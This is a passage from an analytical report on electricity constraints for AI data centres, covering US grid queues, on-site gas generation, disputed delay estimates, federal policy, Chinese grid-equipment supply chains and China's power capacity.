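Speculative requests lengthen the queue. Developers often ask several utilities for power for one project, or apply before they have any customers. In 2023 AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data-centre requests around Columbus because it could not tell which were serious. Two years later Ohio's regulator let the utility charge large data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13.

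### Building a private power plant

Developers who don't want to wait can generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. A site isolated from the grid needs spare generators because it can't rely on hundreds of other power plants when one of its own breaks down. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, part of a 2026 special report, calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Sites also add batteries because AI computing makes demand swing by more than half of a server's rated power within a second, faster than a gas turbine can easily adjust.

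Colossus 2 shows how fast a company can build and power a data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite and drone images and the owner's filings. Workers began clearing land in Memphis in February 2025. By October the site had batteries, gas turbines and 239 megawatts of IT power, and by June 2026 it had 946 megawatts. The company put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Speed had a downside for the neighbours of its earlier Memphis site, Colossus 1. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate lung disease, spiked near that site after the company installed turbines.

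Oracle's development of a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico has gone much less smoothly. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), traces the project through its permit files. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas plants and requested permission for each to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The officials received about 7,000 public comments, postponed their decision and ordered a hearing.

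In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. The fuel cells also needed gas, from a pipeline that had not been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, and Epoch AI projects completion in 2028.

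The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to serve data centres worldwide by 2030. Buyers already wait years for large turbines, so an on-site plant may save little time for companies that have not yet ordered turbines.

### How much is late

The most widely repeated evidence of a power shortage comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a company that sells data on energy projects. Early in 2026 it estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due to open worldwide that year would not open by December. Developers had planned at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that only 5 gigawatts was under construction and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a source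 of power. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition for the expected delays.

Sightline originally estimated delays to data centres worldwide, but the claim changed as it spread. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, about 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction, in an article about Chinese electrical parts. Within days, other outlets reported that half of American data centres faced delay or cancellation.

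Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the American figures are badly wrong. They report that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months, and their forecast for space that others build and lease out changed by less than 5%. They think Sightline counted projects with an announced opening date but no financing, equipment or grid agreement.

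SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, and most of the data behind it is again private, but its objection is a good one. A project without money or equipment would not have opened in 2026 even if power had been plentiful, so the share of projects running late partly reflects their developers' optimism. Even a well-known cancellation may have little to do with electricity. According to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback*, OpenAI and Oracle decided not to expand their Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's shifting forecasts of its own demand. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner of the expansion.

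Connection queues need similar treatment. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for at least 87% of this. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand, but they consider about 46 gigawatts of data centres real, which is still more than half of the state's record demand.

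The IEA treats the shortage as a serious constraint but expects growth to continue. It projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and considers much faster growth less likely than before because of bottlenecks in grids, turbines and chips. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average of about 108 gigawatts across all the world's data centres. Ostrovsky extends the recent trend and projects that American AI data centres alone will demand 100 gigawatts by then. A grid that could meet the IEA's forecast might fall far short of the demand Ostrovsky projects.

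### Whether chips are scarcer

Researchers at Epoch AI have been among the main sceptics of a power shortage. A December 2025 newsletter by Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky and Akimitsu both point out that electricity costs little compared with the hardware.

Colossus 2 gives an idea of the proportions. Epoch AI estimates that its first 946 megawatts cost $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the owner writes that off over five years, it comes to $7.6 billion a year. (This is a simplification, since buildings last longer than chips.) A site of this kind would draw about one gigawatt on average, because the extra power for cooling roughly cancels out the hours when chips are idle. At $80 per megawatt-hour, close to what American industry pays, a year's electricity costs

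8.76 million megawatt-hours × $80 ≈ $0.7 billion

Electricity accounts for about 8% of the combined cost of equipment and electricity, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 8%. Operators can therefore afford gas turbines, batteries and other expensive ways of getting power early. Leaving a finished site idle for a month wastes about $630 million of equipment, nearly as much as a year of electricity costs.

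Flexible demand could free a lot of existing capacity, because utilities build for a few peak hours and have power to spare for most of the year. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the American grid could serve another 76 gigawatts, according to an estimate that Ostrovsky cites. For one site, that cut equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Interrupting a training run is expensive, and the lines near a particular site may not have room even if the national grid does.

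A shortage of power should leave companies with chips they can't use, and there is some evidence that it has. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that his company had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". But if this were common, companies would soon have bought fewer chips, and a year later demand for Nvidia's chips still far exceeded supply. The IEA also expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. So chips and memory have probably limited total American computing capacity more than electricity has in 2026. Electricity has had more effect on where new sites go and which companies open theirs on time. It could become the main limit on capacity if memory factories expand faster than the grid.

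### The electron gap

The best-known argument that power will decide the contest with China is OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) introduced the phrase "electron gap" in September 2025 for China's lead in adding electricity capacity. Lehane's letter the next month turned it into a request for federal action. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leadership in AI brings economic and military strength, and it depends on electricity.
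2. China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51.
3. If the gap persists, the United States will lose its lead in AI.
4. The government should therefore set a target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, and help to meet it.

The first premise is true but incomplete. AI needs other things besides electricity, and having more electricity than the chips can use doesn't help.

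The figures for new capacity measure the most that new plants could produce, rather than what they do produce. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which generates nothing at night and far less over a year than the same capacity of nuclear power. The comparison with China also covers electricity for every purpose, and China has many more factories and homes to supply than data centres.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. The United States would lose its lead for this reason only if it ran out of power for data centres, and that does not depend on how much China builds. Anthropic's estimate of 50 gigawatts by 2028 is about what the country added in 2024, although not all of that was firm. Even Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts by 2030 would require adding perhaps 20 gigawatts a year for AI.

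The target of 100 gigawatts a year is therefore several times what AI seems to need. Lehane says it would also cover other growth in demand and replace retiring plants. Over five years it would add 500 gigawatts to the 1,251 the country had in total. But a power plant in the wrong region doesn't help a data centre waiting for power in Ohio. Some of the letter's smaller proposals fit the problem better, including faster approval of transmission lines, quicker connections for data centres that can reduce their demand, and training for electricians.

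OpenAI would gain directly from this programme. When Lehane wrote, the company had announced nearly 7 gigawatts of Stargate data centres at a cost of more than $400 billion. He asked the government to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres, which would lower that cost, and to offer loans and grants to manufacturers of the equipment they need. By April 2026 only 0.3 gigawatts of Stargate was running, according to Epoch AI, which expected the total to pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. With so much to build, OpenAI has good reason to describe its own construction schedule as a national emergency, though that does not make its argument wrong.

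### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense departments to lease federal land for AI data centres, with developers supplying enough clean power to match their use. Six days later, on his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. In July he replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, which directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and for the lines and power plants that serve them. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants but leaves out wind and solar. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

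Grid rules are harder for a president to change because authority is divided. FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale power markets, while states oversee local utilities and approve most power lines. Most of Texas is on a separate grid that is largely outside FERC's control. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting new loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission network and to speed up the process for customers who agree to cut their use when supplies are tight. States objected that they have authority over these connections. In December FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, to write clear rules for data centres that connect beside a power plant.

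Texas acted sooner with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, which requires large customers to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and accept power cuts in an emergency. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the law slowed speculative requests for connections.

In late 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for rebuilding about 5,000 miles of AEP's transmission lines and lent $1 billion to help restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. It has also used emergency powers to keep old coal plants open, starting with one in Michigan that was due to close in May 2025.

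By 2026 household bills had become part of the problem. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76%, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. In January the White House and several governors urged the grid operator PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would finance new power plants through 15-year contracts. In March leading AI companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. Local opposition has continued. Legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause data-centre construction by April, and Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

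Other federal policies have made the shortage harder to relieve. The tax law of July 2025 phases out credits for wind and solar power, and the Interior Department has added reviews for such projects on federal land. Neither source can supply power on demand by itself, but solar farms with batteries are among the quickest plants to build while gas turbines are scarce. Faster federal permits also don't affect state decisions. New Mexico could still refuse to let a pipeline cross state land, and OpenAI's campus there is waiting for gas.

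## Chinese equipment in the American power supply

Any foreign leverage over the American power supply would come mainly through equipment, because the United States imports most of its large transformers and many of its grid batteries.

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, covers data centres that buy power from the grid, those that generate it on their own side of the utility's meter, and those that run off the grid on "bridge power", usually until a connection is ready. The researchers identify the electrical equipment these projects need and assess how weaknesses in its supply chains affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. They find that many of the critical supply chains are vulnerable, and that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

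A site connected to the grid needs large transformers, while one with its own power plant needs gas turbines or some other generator. Both need switchgear, and more and more sites use batteries.

A supply chain can be vulnerable without China controlling it. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, has the most detailed trade figures. The coalition lobbies for American manufacturers and wants the government to consider tariffs on imported grid equipment, but its figures come from public customs records.

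| Customs category | US imports, 2025 | China's share, 2020 | China's share, 2025 | Largest supplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and related equipment | $35.4 billion | 27% | 10% | Mexico (18%) |
| Switchgear | $21.7 billion | 14% | 6% | Mexico (40%) |
| Lithium-ion batteries | about $20 billion | 44% | 59% | China (59%) |

These figures include equipment for every use, not only data centres. They also show only where a product was shipped from, so a Mexican transformer with a Chinese core counts as Mexican.

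### Large transformers

Power lines run at high voltage to reduce losses. A line with resistance R that carries power P at voltage V loses roughly

(P ÷ V)² × R

as heat, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it again, in stages, for the customer. Each one has two copper windings around a steel core, and the ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of turns in the windings. To turn 345,000 volts into 34,500, one winding needs ten times as many turns as the other.

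Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a 100 MVA unit can carry about 100 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus therefore needs at least ten of that size, plus spares.

The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers and half of the smaller ones that serve streets and buildings. The average wait is two and a half years, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America reports waits of up to five years for high-power units. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Factories need skilled workers to build transformers largely by hand, and each utility orders its own design. American tariffs have added to the problem by raising the price of imported transformers and of the steel and copper that American factories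 need. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores.

China's 10% share is a poor measure of its role in this market, because the customs category used to calculate it also includes power converters and inductors, which go into all kinds of electronics. The Climate Leadership Council counted only transformers and found that Mexico supplied 34% of imports by value, nearly twice its share of the broad category. China's share could differ just as much. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) puts China's share at over half for low-voltage transformers. The Chinese financial site CFi (2026) reported that Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University told CNBC the share was close to 30% in some categories of transformers and switchgear.

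Chinese deliveries have also grown while China's share by value has fallen. The coalition cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which counted more than 8,000 high-power transformers imported from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Most of these can't have been very large. Even if they accounted for all $3.6 billion that the United States spent on Chinese goods in the broad category that year, they would have cost an average of $450,000 each, and the largest transformers cost millions.

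The largest transformers matter most to big data centres. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Boucher, also quoted by CFi, says that the shortage is worst above 100 MVA, and that data centres have turned to Chinese makers of these transformers for faster delivery. A Chinese refusal to sell would hurt those projects badly. Boucher puts the current shortage across the whole transformer market at 15%. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) cites a Johns Hopkins study which found that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25%, and that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests that supply would stop.

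Large transformers are a bottleneck. According to the commentator Powell, in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions*, China holds about half of the world market but doesn't dominate transformers as it does rare earths. If China stopped selling to the United States and sold more elsewhere, factories in South Korea or Mexico would have more capacity for American orders. That would take time, because a transformer built for one utility rarely suits another.

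China might have more leverage over the materials used in transformers than over the transformers themselves. The Climate Leadership Council distinguishes direct exposure, through transformers bought from China, from indirect exposure, through Chinese inputs to transformers made elsewhere. It cites China's suspended rules on foreign-made magnets as a precedent for controlling such inputs. But Japan and South Korea also make transformer steel, and China has much less control over refined copper than over rare earths.

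Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy have each committed $1 billion to expanding production. In April 2026 the White House declared grid equipment essential to national defence, which made federal support for American factories possible. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the president on infrastructure, ranks domestic production as the safest source, followed by Canada and Mexico and then by allies overseas. Some developers can't wait for new production. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants.

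### Did the transformers go through Vietnam?

The Coalition for a Prosperous America suspects that some Chinese transformers now reach the United States through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. Between 2020 and 2025, China's exports to Vietnam in the broad category that includes transformers rose from $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion, while American imports from Vietnam rose from $0.6 billion to $2.1 billion. The coalition calls the similar increases a "signature of potential transshipment".

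This is enough to justify an investigation but doesn't prove rerouting, because two totals can rise by the same amount without containing the same goods. Vietnam assembles phones and computers, which need converters and inductors, so some of the Chinese shipments were probably parts for other products. Chinese companies have also moved factories to Vietnam. If workers there build a transformer from Chinese parts, it may legally count as Vietnamese, depending on how much of the work they do.

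Thailand doesn't fit the pattern as well. Its transformer exports to the United States grew by $2.5 billion, more than twice the $1.1 billion increase in its imports from China, and the coalition accepts that much of this growth probably came from real Thai production. Better evidence would come from narrower customs codes, records of individual shipments or unit prices, which SemiAnalysis used in its work on chip smuggling.

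Even if the coalition is right, rerouting would explain only part of the fall in China's share. Adding the whole increase in China's exports to Vietnam and Thailand to its direct sales gives

(3.6 + 1.5 + 1.1) ÷ 35.4 ≈ 18%

which is still well below the 27% of 2020. In dollars, though, it would turn a fall into a rise. China's direct sales went from about $4.3 billion to $3.6 billion, but with the suspected goods included they would have reached $6.2 billion.

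### Switchgear

Switchgear means the switches, circuit breakers and fuses that control the flow of power through a site, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. A data centre can't run safely without switchgear, because when a cable fails, a breaker cuts it off before the fault can damage other equipment or shut down the whole building.

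Switchgear is also scarce, but China has little power over the American supply. After Mexico, the main suppliers are Canada, with 9% of American imports, and Germany and China, with 6% each. The coalition checked whether Mexico was passing on Chinese goods. Mexico exported $41.5 billion of switchgear to the United States over the period and imported only $0.46 billion from China, so very little of what it exported can have been finished Chinese equipment, though the exports may still contain Chinese parts.

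The customs category covers assembled panels and cabinets but not circuit breakers shipped separately. This may be one reason Dvorkin's figure of nearly 30% for some categories is so much higher. A developer who needs a particular breaker could still depend on a Chinese maker, but the switchgear bottleneck as a whole mostly involves friendly countries.

### Batteries and what goes into them

Batteries smooth the swings in a data centre's demand and keep it running through short power interruptions. They can also help it connect to the grid sooner if the operator agrees to use stored power at peak times. Most new grid batteries use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which costs about 35% less to make than the main alternative, a mixture of nickel, manganese and cobalt. LFP batteries also last longer and are less likely to overheat.

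China supplies 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports, down from a peak of 71% in 2023. That figure includes batteries for cars and phones, but the Economic and Security Review Commission also puts the Chinese share of complete storage systems at over half. American factories are replacing some of these imports. By early 2026 they could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year, up from 7 in 2023, and make 20 gigawatt-hours of cells, about a third of what the domestic market needs.

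The factories still depend on China for the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, which takes in lithium ions when the battery discharges and releases them when it charges. In an LFP battery, the cathode is a fine powder of lithium, iron and phosphate coated onto metal foil. None of these ingredients is especially rare, but the coalition reports that China makes 99% of the world's LFP cathode material and that nobody else makes it on a large scale. By Akimitsu's method, that gives a concentration index of at least 9,801, almost the same as for gallium.

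In July 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce restricted exports of the technology for making battery cathode powder. An American battery factory can still buy the powder from China, but a Chinese company needs permission to help build a cathode plant abroad. Like American controls on chipmaking tools, these restrictions make it harder for the other country to replace what it now imports. They do little immediate harm, but they help China keep its position as a supplier.

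Washington is pushing companies to leave Chinese suppliers sooner. The tax law of July 2025 denies credits to storage projects that rely too heavily on "prohibited foreign entities", a category that includes many Chinese companies. If C is the direct cost of the equipment that counts and F is the part that comes from such entities, the test uses the ratio

(C − F) ÷ C

The law sets a minimum of 55% for storage projects that begin construction in 2026, rising to 75% for those begun after 2029. The coalition gives the 2026 minimum as 60%, which is the threshold for manufacturers claiming a separate credit for battery components.

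The coalition warns that much of the planned American battery industry may never be built, because manufacturers can't find enough cathode material outside China. That seems too pessimistic for the first few years. A project can spend 45% of the counted cost on prohibited suppliers, so a battery made in America with only its cathode powder from China could well qualify for the tax credit. Qualifying will become much harder as the threshold rises. The limit also applies only to companies that want the credit, so a data-centre owner in a hurry can give it up and buy a Chinese battery.

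Ford's conversion of a Kentucky car-battery plant shows how hard it is to separate the two industries. The company is spending $2 billion so that the plant can make LFP cells for storage, using technology licensed from China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker. The licence predates the tax law and is reportedly exempt from the new restrictions.

LFP cathode material is a chokepoint for American battery makers because China dominates production and a new industry elsewhere would take years to build. It is a weaker chokepoint for data centres, because their existing batteries would keep working after a cut-off and new sites could use nickel-based batteries. If LFP batteries cost 35% less to make, nickel-based ones cost about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). An AI company can afford that, since all of a data centre's electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of its construction cost. But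 switching would still leave some dependence on China, which also refines most of the world's cobalt, an ingredient in many nickel-based batteries.

Stopping battery exports would also cost China far more than withholding gallium, since it sold the United States $16.5 billion of lithium-ion batteries in 2024. Withholding only the cathode powder would cost China less and hurt American factories most, but it would give other countries a strong reason to start making their own.

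### Gas turbines and yttrium

GE Vernova in the United States and Siemens Energy in Germany are among the main manufacturers of gas turbines, and both have backlogs of several years. HSToday's *Interdependency* reports that turbines and high-voltage transformers can take two to five years to arrive. Some buyers are turning to China to get around this bottleneck among allied suppliers. Caixin's *China's Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) reports that Chinese makers of turbines and turbine parts are among the companies benefiting from the demand.

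China's possible leverage over Western turbines comes from a thin ceramic coating. The gas that drives the first rows of blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers cool the blades from inside with air and insulate them with zirconium oxide. Pure zirconium oxide changes its crystal structure as it heats and cools, and the resulting change in volume cracks it. Adding a little yttrium oxide prevents this.

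Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, link the rush for gas turbines to American reliance on Chinese yttrium, which is used in turbine coatings. Aerospace manufacturers use the same kind of coating in jet engines and had to ration yttrium after China's April 2025 export controls. But there is no public evidence that the shortage has stopped a manufacturer from delivering power turbines. Buyers are waiting longer for turbines because factory capacity is limited, and more yttrium would not increase it.

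Yttrium is still the closest thing to a chokepoint in gas power. China dominates the supply, and engineers can't replace the yttrium-based ceramic that coats turbine blades without long testing. Unlike a halt in transformer or battery exports, a long cut-off could also affect plants already running, because operators have to replace or recoat worn blades after several years. Developers who choose fuel cells over turbines don't necessarily avoid the problem, since many solid-oxide cells use the same ceramic or one made with scandium, another metal on China's control list. A stockpile would help a lot, because each blade needs very little yttrium.

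### Remote access to grid equipment

Withholding equipment mostly slows new construction, but a government with access to the controls of installed equipment could cut off electricity that American data centres already use.

The most obvious target is the inverter, which turns the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Manufacturers often keep a remote connection to their inverters to find faults and update the software. Anyone who gained control of that connection could order thousands of inverters to disconnect from the grid at once. The sudden loss of power would lower the grid's frequency, and if reserves couldn't replace it quickly, other equipment would disconnect to prevent damage.

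Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) warns of unencrypted communications and permanent remote access in digital grid equipment. It also reports that Chinese companies make 70–90% of essential components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. Those figures are for production, and the Chinese share of equipment installed on American grids may be quite different. NAESB, which sets standards for the North American energy industry, has noted that equipment occasionally contains connections missing from its list of parts. Such a connection is a weakness even if nobody added it maliciously.

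Evidence of deliberate sabotage is thin. A commentary in War on the Rocks says that an American counterintelligence agency discovered "backdoor electronics" in a Chinese-made high-voltage transformer. The government would have had good reason to cite such a discovery when it restricted foreign equipment in August 2026, but the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) says only that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". Officials may want to keep the details secret, but outsiders have little reason to treat the discovery as established.

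Even so, the risk deserves attention, because a hostile government wouldn't need a hidden device if a supplier under its authority already had ordinary maintenance access. It would probably save such an attack for a war or a severe crisis, because engineers would close the connection once they found it, and Americans would treat a blackout, unlike a delayed export licence, as an attack.

President Trump's Executive Order 14421 covers inverters, storage batteries, transformers, turbines and backup power systems, among other equipment. It bans new purchases and installations if the Energy Department finds that they involve a "covered foreign entity" and pose an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption. The department can also require owners to isolate or remove equipment they already have, although it must first consider reliability and whether replacements are available. McGuireWoods' *Executive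 Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) notes that much of the text repeats a 2020 order, which the Biden administration suspended in January 2021, but the powers over installed equipment are new.

The order treats two different problems together. A transformer's steel core and copper windings cannot be switched off from abroad, but the monitoring devices attached to it might contain something that can. Gordon recommends restricting parts that can communicate remotely, but not materials such as steel and copper. Industry groups similarly argued in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) that the limits should depend on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper, also starts from the premise that components carry different risks.

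A broad ban on Chinese equipment would cause some of the harm that officials fear from China. Boucher warns that restricting Chinese transformers would make the shortage much worse, and projects that bought Chinese units to save time would have to wait for other suppliers. Replacing Chinese inverters or their control systems would also be expensive, but it would at least remove a possible way into the grid.

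In September the Energy Department asked companies how it should define foreign-made equipment and how it should deal with equipment they had already installed, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). The department had not yet named the covered countries, although McGuireWoods expects China to be among them. Its rules are due by 24 December 2026. The ban applies to transactions begun after 26 August, including some under older contracts, so a developer who orders a Chinese transformer before the rules appear can't be sure of being allowed to install it.

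## China's electricity and what it can do for training

In 2025 China put about 320,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of new high-voltage transformers into service, equivalent to 3,200 of the 100 MVA units that American developers wait years to buy. The transformer figure comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which also puts the country's electricity output that year at 10,575 terawatt-hours. Yew and Wen calculate in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026) that this output was about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times what the United States generated.

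Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips at little extra cost, but China still has to obtain the chips. Many people believe its electricity supply is large enough to make up for weaker chips. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that Jensen Huang warned in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", partly because of its lower energy costs, but argues that the alarm is overblown.

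### Growth in supply and in demand

China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, a 16.1% increase that brought its total to 3,891 gigawatts. Solar accounted for 315 gigawatts of the increase and wind for 119, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Most of the rest was thermal power, mainly coal. Solar made up 31% of the country's capacity at the end of the year but produced only 11% of its electricity that year.

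The government aims to have 5,400 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, according to Zhang Lulu (2026) in *China's new energy roadmap shifts focus from capacity expansion to system building*, published by the state-run site China.org.cn. That means adding 1,500 gigawatts in five years, or 300 a year, well below the pace of 2025. Construction has already slowed. Frost, Qin and Chien (2026) found in *China Energy and Emissions Trends* that China added 70% less solar capacity in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, when developers were rushing to finish before a less generous pricing policy began.

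Even the slower pace leaves plenty of electricity for AI. China aims to generate more than 4,000 terawatt-hours a year from wind and solar by 2030, up from about 2,300 in 2025, according to the state-media report *China unveils five-year plan for renewable energy development* (Xinhua, 2026). *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese data centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and are officially projected to use around 800 in 2030. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects only 479. On the official projection, data centres would need an extra 630 terawatt-hours a year, a little over a third of the planned increase from wind and solar.

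Data centres will compete with factories, cars and homes for the new power. The research firm Bernstein expects China's total consumption to reach 13,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, so data centres would account for roughly a fifth of the growth under the official projection and less under Wood Mackenzie's.

Prices are harder to compare. Reuters cites Bank of America analysts who found that Chinese industrial electricity bills are on average 30% lower than American ones. Ma's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* translates a November 2025 article by the Chinese firm Weijin Research that gives a larger difference. The article puts the price for subsidised data centres in western China below 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents.

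Few Chinese companies may pay as little as 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Weijin article also says that a large cloud company pays 8–9 billion yuan a year to power a one-gigawatt data centre. A constant gigawatt comes to 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the company would be paying 0.9 to 1 yuan, or 13 to 14 cents, per kilowatt-hour. If the gigawatt counts only computing equipment, the bill might also cover electricity for cooling, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, 5.6 cents is closer to the best available price than to the usual one.

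### Could outsiders restrict it?

China's exposure depends on how much of its electricity comes from each fuel and how much of that fuel it imports.

| Source | Output in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | Share | Imported fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 6,327 | 60% | 9% of coal, about 40% of gas |
| Hydropower | 1,462 | 14% | None |
| Solar | 1,173 | 11% | None |
| Wind | 1,128 | 11% | None |
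| Nuclear | 485 | 5% | Much of the uranium |

The import shares for coal and gas are calculated from the statistics bureau's production and trade figures. China mined 4.85 billion tonnes of coal in 2025 and imported 0.49 billion, some of it for making steel. It depends much more on foreign gas, but gas provides only about 3% of its electricity, according to Ember's *Gas growth slows as clean power dominates new demand growth*.

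Coal's own share is about 55%, because Chinese statistics count gas and biomass plants as thermal too. If China imported all its uranium, which overstates the dependence, the share of its electricity that relied on foreign fuel would be

(55% × 0.09) + (3% × 0.40) + 4.6% ≈ 11%

No single country could withhold all the coal, gas and uranium that China imports. A blockade would have to stop shipments from many suppliers, and it would affect nuclear power slowly because a reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, reports that China also holds large uranium stockpiles and has turned increasingly to Kazakhstan for supplies.

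China could also replace much of the lost output with coal. Global Energy Monitor reports that the average Chinese coal plant ran for 1,998 hours in the first half of 2026, or 46% of the time. Its figures imply a coal fleet of about 1,250 gigawatts. Replacing the output of every gas and nuclear plant in the country would require each coal plant to run for roughly 640 more hours a year. The mines would have to supply the extra coal, but the calculation does not depend on a foreign government's cooperation.

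### What the Gulf crisis did

The disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested this. The Middle East supplied about half of China's crude oil imports and a third of its liquefied natural gas, according to RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal. Qatar supplied 27% of the liquefied gas, but this was only about 6% of all the gas China used, because most of the rest came from Chinese wells or through pipelines.

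China's gas imports fell by around 11% in March, to their lowest level since October 2022, according to CREA's *China energy and emissions trends* (2026). They were rising again by June, and were down only 3.4% for the first half of the year. Frost and colleagues estimated that gas-fired generation fell 18.1% in June, but this figure was preliminary and based partly on the previous year's mix of fuels. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, later put the fall for the second quarter at 1.2%. Even an 18.1% fall would have reduced China's electricity generation by only about half a percent.

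China's coal-fired generation rose 3.4% in the first half of 2026. Global Energy Monitor attributes the rise to new coal plants and to wind and solar power that the grid failed to use. It doesn't think the rise was an emergency response, because China's combined coal production and imports fell by 1.4%.

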